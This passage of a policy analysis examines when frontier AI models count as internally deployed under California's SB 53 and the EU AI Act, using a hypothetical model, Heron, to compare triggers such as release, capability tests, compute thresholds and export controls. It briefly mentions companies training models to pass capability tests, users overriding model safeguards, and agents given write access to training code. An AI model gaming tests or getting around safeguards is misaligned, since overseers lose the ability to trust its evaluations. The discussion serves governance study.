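Before Microsoft and OpenAI next amended the agreement, in April 2026, they issued a joint statement that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its access to intellectual property "across OpenAI models". OpenAI (2026) then announced that Microsoft would still have a licence for "models and products" through 2032, but that it would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention research IP or internal-only models. The old rule may still apply because the companies didn't amend it, internal models may now count as "models" under the licence, or Microsoft may have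 lost its rights to them. The two announcements don't establish which is true, how Microsoft gets a model it has rights to, or whether its engineers have ever run one that OpenAI kept for itself.

Microsoft's shareholding is a poor guide to its access. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that the stake fell from about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, but nothing in the announcements makes the licence depend on the percentage. Microsoft is a supplier to OpenAI as well as an owner and licensee. The article reports that Microsoft received $10 billion from their commercial agreements in a single quarter, from cloud services and revenue sharing that it didn't break down.

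### Shares, licences, hosting and use

Amazon and Google both own minority stakes in Anthropic, supply it with computing power and sell access to Claude through their cloud platforms. As a Glasswing partner, Google also had access to Claude Mythos Preview for its own security work. To decide whether Anthropic has deployed a model to Google, one has to separate Google's roles as investor, computing supplier, reseller and user.

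Owning shares gives an investor a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but it doesn't let the investor prompt the model. If the stake amounts to control, however, the investor's revenue counts towards SB 53's size threshold. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would become a large developer if a company with $1 billion in revenue controlled it.

*Holding a licence* gives a company permission to use a model, but not the means to use it. In California, it isn't clear that a developer has made a model "available" before the licensee can get access to it. Developers face more risk in the EU, because the Blue Guide treats an agreement to transfer "any other right" as making a product available, even without a handover. The guide also requires that the manufacturer has already made the product, so a licence for all future models makes none of them available when the parties sign it. But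 on a literal reading, each new model might become available to the licensee as soon as the developer finished it. A developer could answer that the guide also requires end use on the Union market, so a licence used only in the United States wouldn't count.

*Hosting the weights* means storing them on the host's computers. It would be unreasonable to call this deployment, even though SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for "copying" and a cloud company necessarily copies the files it stores. The developer is renting the machine, and the host gets no right to do anything with the model. Hosting does create a security risk, because the host's staff may be able to access the weights. SB 53 addresses that risk separately by requiring large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties".

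A company counts as a user when it runs the model for its own purposes. If Google hosted an unreleased Claude model without its engineers using it, that wouldn't be deployment to Google. It would become deployment to Google once the engineers used the model to fix Google's code, as they did under Glasswing. It is unclear from public information whether Amazon or Google can use Anthropic's unreleased models outside programmes like Glasswing.

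### Contractors and "personnel"

Meta restricts internal deployment to its "personnel" but leaves that word out of its list of definitions. It uses "employees" when describing its whistleblower protections, which suggests that "personnel" is a wider group and might include contractors, but Meta doesn't confirm this.

Contractors use models for different purposes, which affects whether their access counts as deployment in California. A data labeller at an outsourcing firm might choose the better of two answers from a model. Her access helps to develop the model, so it isn't deployment even if she is a third party. A contract programmer who uses the same model to repair the developer's billing software isn't developing or evaluating the model. If an independent contractor counts as a third party, the developer has deployed the model to him, although giving an employee access for identical work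 wouldn't be deployment.

Seconded staff are employees whom one company lends to another. For example, an engineer might stay on an investor's payroll but spend a year at the developer, working on its projects and reporting to its managers. She should be treated as an insider even though the investor pays her. But if she sends the model's answers back to the investor, it also gets some of the benefits of access.

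SB 53's special whistleblower protections for people who work on critical risks cover only employees, not contractors. If a developer hired contractors to test its internal models, its safety team might therefore lack these protections unless a court decided that the contractors were employees.

### Control, contracts and safeguards

Three tests could replace the vague word "organisation". A *control test* includes every company under the same control as the developer. A *contract test* includes people who have agreed to use the model only on the developer's behalf. A *safeguard test* includes anyone against whom the developer can enforce its safeguards, for example by logging what they do, limiting their permissions and cutting off their access.

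| Who uses the model | Control test | Contract test | Safeguard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sister company, for its own products, on its own servers | Internal | External | External |
| A contractor, on the developer's laptop | External | Internal | Internal |
| An investor with 24%, running its own copy | External | External | External |
| An ordinary customer, through the paid interface | External | External | Internal |
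| An employee who can switch off the logs | Internal | Internal | External |

Under the control test, a developer can't make its researchers outsiders by moving them into a new subsidiary. But the test also counts chemists at a sister company as insiders, even if the developer doesn't know what they do with the model, and it excludes contractors who work in the developer's own office.

The safeguard test follows the risk more closely, but it gives absurd results for customers and employees. Developers can monitor and block anyone who uses a paid interface, so almost all their customers would be internal users. A careless developer that couldn't monitor its own staff would have no internal deployment, and might escape the rules it most needed.

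The contract test produces the most sensible classifications in the table, but developers write their own contracts, so one could call a bank a "contractor" that detects fraud on the developer's behalf. A regulator would have to ask who keeps the results, as it would for a customer relabelled as a tester. On that basis, the Dublin engineer would be internal because her work goes to the developer, and a sister company that designed its own drugs would be external. AlphaEvolve would still be hard to classify because Google and Google DeepMind both benefited from the better use of Google's data centres.

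The safeguard test is still useful as a condition of access. Before giving an unreleased model to a sister company or a contractor, a developer could be required to show that its monitoring will cover the recipient too. If the recipient wants to run the weights on its own servers, where the developer can't see the logs or switch the model off, the developer would need to assess that access separately, whether or not it counts as internal deployment.

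## Rules that attach duties to something other than deployment

The definition of deployment matters to a developer mainly because it determines which legal duties apply and when they start. A law could avoid some disputes over the definition by attaching duties to something else, such as a test result, the start of training or the size of the company.

### One model, seven dates

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco, with an office in Dublin, trains a model called Heron using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some researchers start working with a snapshot of the model before training ends on 25 March.

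The access test in the table is the definition from Stix and colleagues, which requires exclusive access. The AI Act column shows whether each use alone would bring Heron under the Act. A developer that already plans to sell the model in the EU has to assess the model's risks from the start of training, regardless of these uses.

| Event | Access test | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | Duty that starts |
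|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March: ten researchers in San Francisco fix code with a snapshot | Internal deployment | Internal use, probably not "extensive" | Probably not covered | California: any risk assessment goes into the next confidential summary |
| 15 March: Heron grades training data for its successor | No change | **Disputed**: is this "extensive" use? | **Disputed**: is grading "essential" to a product, and does it count outside the EU? | California: the review promised in the developer's framework, if the use is extensive |
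| 1 April: all staff get access, and engineers in Dublin maintain a chatbot with it | No change | Internal use, almost certainly extensive | System covered; **disputed** for the model | California: the same review, before access opens. EU: systemic-risk duties, if the model is covered |
| 20 April: agents get write access to training code | **Disputed**: is this a new system? | Still internal use | No new status | None with its own date |
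| 10 May: a sister company in Paris uses Heron for its own products | **Disputed**: one organisation or two? | **Disputed**: is it a third party? | **Disputed**: is sharing within a group "supply"? | California: transparency report, if it is a third party. EU: systemic-risk duties, if this is supply |
| 1 June: 40 partners, half of them in the EU, secure their own software with it | External | Deployment | Model on the market | California: transparency report. EU: systemic-risk duties. Both may already apply |
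| 1 September: public release | External | Already deployed | Already on the market | None, unless the developer has substantially modified Heron |

Lawyers could dispute seven of the 21 classifications, and three of those concern the sister company.

Public release creates no new duty here because the partners' access had already triggered California's report and the EU's rules for models. Without the partners and the sister company, California's report would have been due on 1 September, six months after researchers began working with Heron.

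It is more worrying that no definite duty starts on 20 April. Permission to rewrite training code probably increases the danger more than any other event before June, but it doesn't change Heron's status under either law. California might learn of the permission from the next summary, if the developer has assessed the risk by then.

### The case for waiting until release

A model's release date is public, so a journalist can quickly find out if a company has put a model on sale without publishing the required report. Kwon and Casper add that users, researchers and competitors generate information about a released model, whereas almost everything a regulator knows about an internal one comes from its developer. To enforce a rule about the agents' write access on 20 April, a regulator would first have to learn that Heron existed. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem, in which a regulator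 needs information to show that a company falls under its authority but can't demand that information until it has shown this.

The developer's own reports may not help much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also accuses Anthropic of writing one framework to comply with SB 53 and another "for real". When a model is public, outsiders can at least compare it with the report.

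Wider triggers would also burden research. Suppose a company tries out 200 snapshots a year and releases four models, and each assessment takes two weeks of work. A rule that applies at release would require eight weeks of work a year, while one that applies to every snapshot would require 400, mostly on versions the company soon discards. Kwon and Casper want more oversight of internal systems but accept that a broad rule could discourage useful experiments.

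Regulators have limited capacity as well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a federal requirement for assessment before release would bind only to the extent that the responsible agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the staff and tools to keep pace with releases. An agency that can't keep up with a handful of companies' releases couldn't keep up with their snapshots either.

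Finally, release gives the government leverage, because a company that can't sell its model loses money. One penalty Kwon and Casper consider is restricting external deployment until a developer shows that it has met its internal duties. A regulator can therefore use release to enforce duties that began much earlier.

These are good reasons to keep release as one trigger, but weaker reasons to make it the only one, since a check on 1 September can't prevent damage that Heron's agents do in April. METR made this point in its essay of 17 January 2025, comparing powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which researchers have to secure long before anyone deploys them. But METR also conceded that testing before release is probably necessary, because public access creates other dangers, such as criminals using the model for cyberattacks.

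The idea has since spread. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors" (*The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has changed his emphasis. In June, he wanted the *release* of unsafe models "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier proposals for risk assessments concerned commercially released models. He now wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model or deploy it internally (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

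Jacob Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Heron couldn't grade training data or edit training code until its release on 1 September. The rule is simple, and the public would see every model that was helping to build the next one. But it would give a company a reason to release a dangerous model early so that its researchers could use it. A regulator also couldn't easily tell whether staff were secretly using an unreleased model, so the rule would still depend on information from inside the company.

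### A capability found in testing

A law could name a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software, and impose a duty when tests show that a model has it. Anthropic (2026) proposes something similar in its Advanced AI Framework, which would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks and add revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching improvements in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

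In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that, if slowing down becomes necessary, the government should set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI faster. They aren't certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks.

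Capability thresholds are attractive because they track danger more closely than a release date does. If Heron can break into a bank's network, it can do so in March as well as in September. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that capability thresholds should remain effective longer than limits on computing, since they would still cover a developer that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less of it. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, sought this advantage by covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

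However, the same paper notes that capabilities are hard to measure and that developers generally can't measure them until they have trained the model. Kwon and Casper also worry that companies would train their models to pass the tests.

A capability threshold can identify dangerous models, but the law also needs to set a deadline for testing them. Suppose Heron can already exploit unknown flaws on 1 March, but the developer first checks for this on 15 May. The developer's duties would begin two and a half months late, after the agents had gained write access to training code. METR's minimum was to test before "widespread internal usage", which still requires a definition of when internal use begins and how much of it counts.

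### A training milestone

Computing is much easier to measure. According to the Institute for Law and AI, a developer can estimate the computing for a training run in advance, and the figure is difficult to manipulate. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, imposed reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" certain models. Until the Department of Commerce wrote a more detailed definition, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for those trained primarily on biological sequence data. Under a rule like this, the developer's duties for Heron would begin when it planned the training run, before any of the seven events.

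Starting duties early matters most for theft. METR pointed out that this risk remains even after a developer stops using its model, so it makes sense to require security before the weights exist.

Computing thresholds are imperfect because they use computing as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law and AI gives an example from the 1990s, when US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon exceeded the limit, and officials had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. An AI threshold could have the opposite problem and miss dangerous models, because better algorithms allow developers to build them with less computing than the law specifies.

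Another possible milestone is the end of training. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reported that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary version, waiting 14 days after it finishes training an advanced model.

For Heron, a 14-day wait would end on 8 April, so the developer could still give its agents write access to training code on 20 April. If the legal wait also ran from the end of training, 60 days would delay that access until 24 May and 90 days until 23 June. None of these waits would clearly stop Heron from grading training data on 15 March, because its training hadn't finished. A developer could use snapshots for research throughout training, pause for the waiting period and then carry on. It could also postpone the wait by continuing to make small changes to the weights. The rule would have to cover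 snapshots as well as finished models to be effective.

Some politicians want to forbid training past a certain point. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Such a ban would apply whether a company planned to release the model or keep it in-house.

### Duties on the company

A law can also regulate the company as a whole, regardless of the status of its individual models. California and New York already do this in part by requiring large developers to maintain a safety framework whether or not they are about to deploy anything. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further on security, proposing that developers secure their whole development environment against threats from inside and outside the company and share details with a government agency on request.

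Heron's developer would have these duties before 1 March and after 1 September. Nobody would need to decide whether the Paris company was a third party, or whether grading data counted as extensive use.

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and that requirement could become another duty of this kind. It would partly answer the strongest argument for a release trigger, because someone other than the developer could then see that Heron existed.

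General duties don't tell a company when to act. A developer can have an excellent framework and server security and still give agents write access to its training code without a new assessment. New York's register of developers has a similar limit. Kwon and Casper note that it identifies the companies but not the systems they run internally.

Deciding which companies to cover is also hard. The revenue threshold in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protects small firms, though Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that it frees them from compliance burdens. The threshold could also exclude a small company that had trained a very capable model but sold almost nothing.

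The strongest company-level rule would require a licence to develop frontier models. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes an approach modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*). He argues that no single licensing body could deal with such a broad range of risks, and that licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology with so many uses. These arguments are much weaker against a duty to register or to protect weights.

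### Duties that continue over a model's life

A rule could instead require a developer to reassess a model whenever it changes significantly, from the start of training until the company stops keeping it. The EU's Code of Practice takes this approach for the models it covers. According to Kwon and Casper, changes in the compute used to train or run a model, or in the tools it can use, may require a new evaluation under the Code.

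Of the four alternatives, only this one directly covers the event of 20 April, because write access to training code is a new tool. It also suits models that have no clear moment of deployment. For example, engineers may try a model on one bug, then on ten, and a month later be unable to work without it.

The difficulty is that the developer decides which changes are significant. The Code requires an update when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its earlier safety justification. Kwon and Casper warn that many small changes could add up without meeting that condition.

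Fixed reporting dates avoid that judgement but miss events between them. Heron goes from ten users to agents with write access in 50 days, so the whole change could happen between two quarterly summaries. Closer supervision would help. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear power stations, where inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. But supervising AI developers this way would be expensive, and the government would need inspectors who could understand what they saw.

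According to the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues). This dilemma affects all these choices. California's summaries are partly a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules.

Combining these triggers would leave fewer gaps than relying on any one of them. For Heron, a computing threshold could trigger security requirements before training, and capability tests could be due by the time staff get access. New permissions could then trigger a further assessment, and the first use by outsiders for their own work could trigger a public report. A regulator would still need a way to check the internal dates.

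### A line drawn by nationality

In June 2026, the US government restricted two models regardless of whether they had been deployed. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials reportedly found ways to get around safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

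The restriction covered people inside the United States as well as abroad. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export. Anthropic's statement, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), described the order as "including foreign national Anthropic employees". A US official confirmed that the order suspended foreign nationals' access, but the detail about employees comes from Anthropic.

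It is unclear how Anthropic applied the order to its own staff. Soon afterwards, Financial Express' *Claude Fable's Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* reported that the company hadn't commented on the executives' access. Despite its headline, the article doesn't establish that any particular executive lost access, and a person of Indian origin may be a US citizen. Ordinary export rules also generally exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic's statement doesn't say whether this order did.

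The effect on a developer's research could be large. Ball estimates that foreign nationals make up to half of the research staff at frontier companies. If a similar order had covered Heron on 1 March, up to five of the ten researchers might have had to stop using it on the first day.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). It couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for all of them. On 26 June, the government let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

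An order like this has one advantage over most AI laws: it can apply to a model immediately, whether the users are customers, contractors, affiliates or the developer's own engineers. But nationality is a poor measure of the danger from internal use. An American employee could still misuse the model, or an agent could damage the company's code, and the order might prevent a foreign safety researcher from investigating either problem.

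The order's timing also supports part of the case for a release trigger. Anthropic had given the government a preview of Fable 5 before releasing it, but the Commerce Department did not act until days after the public release, citing reports that users could override the model's safeguards. The public release prompted an order that also applied to employees.
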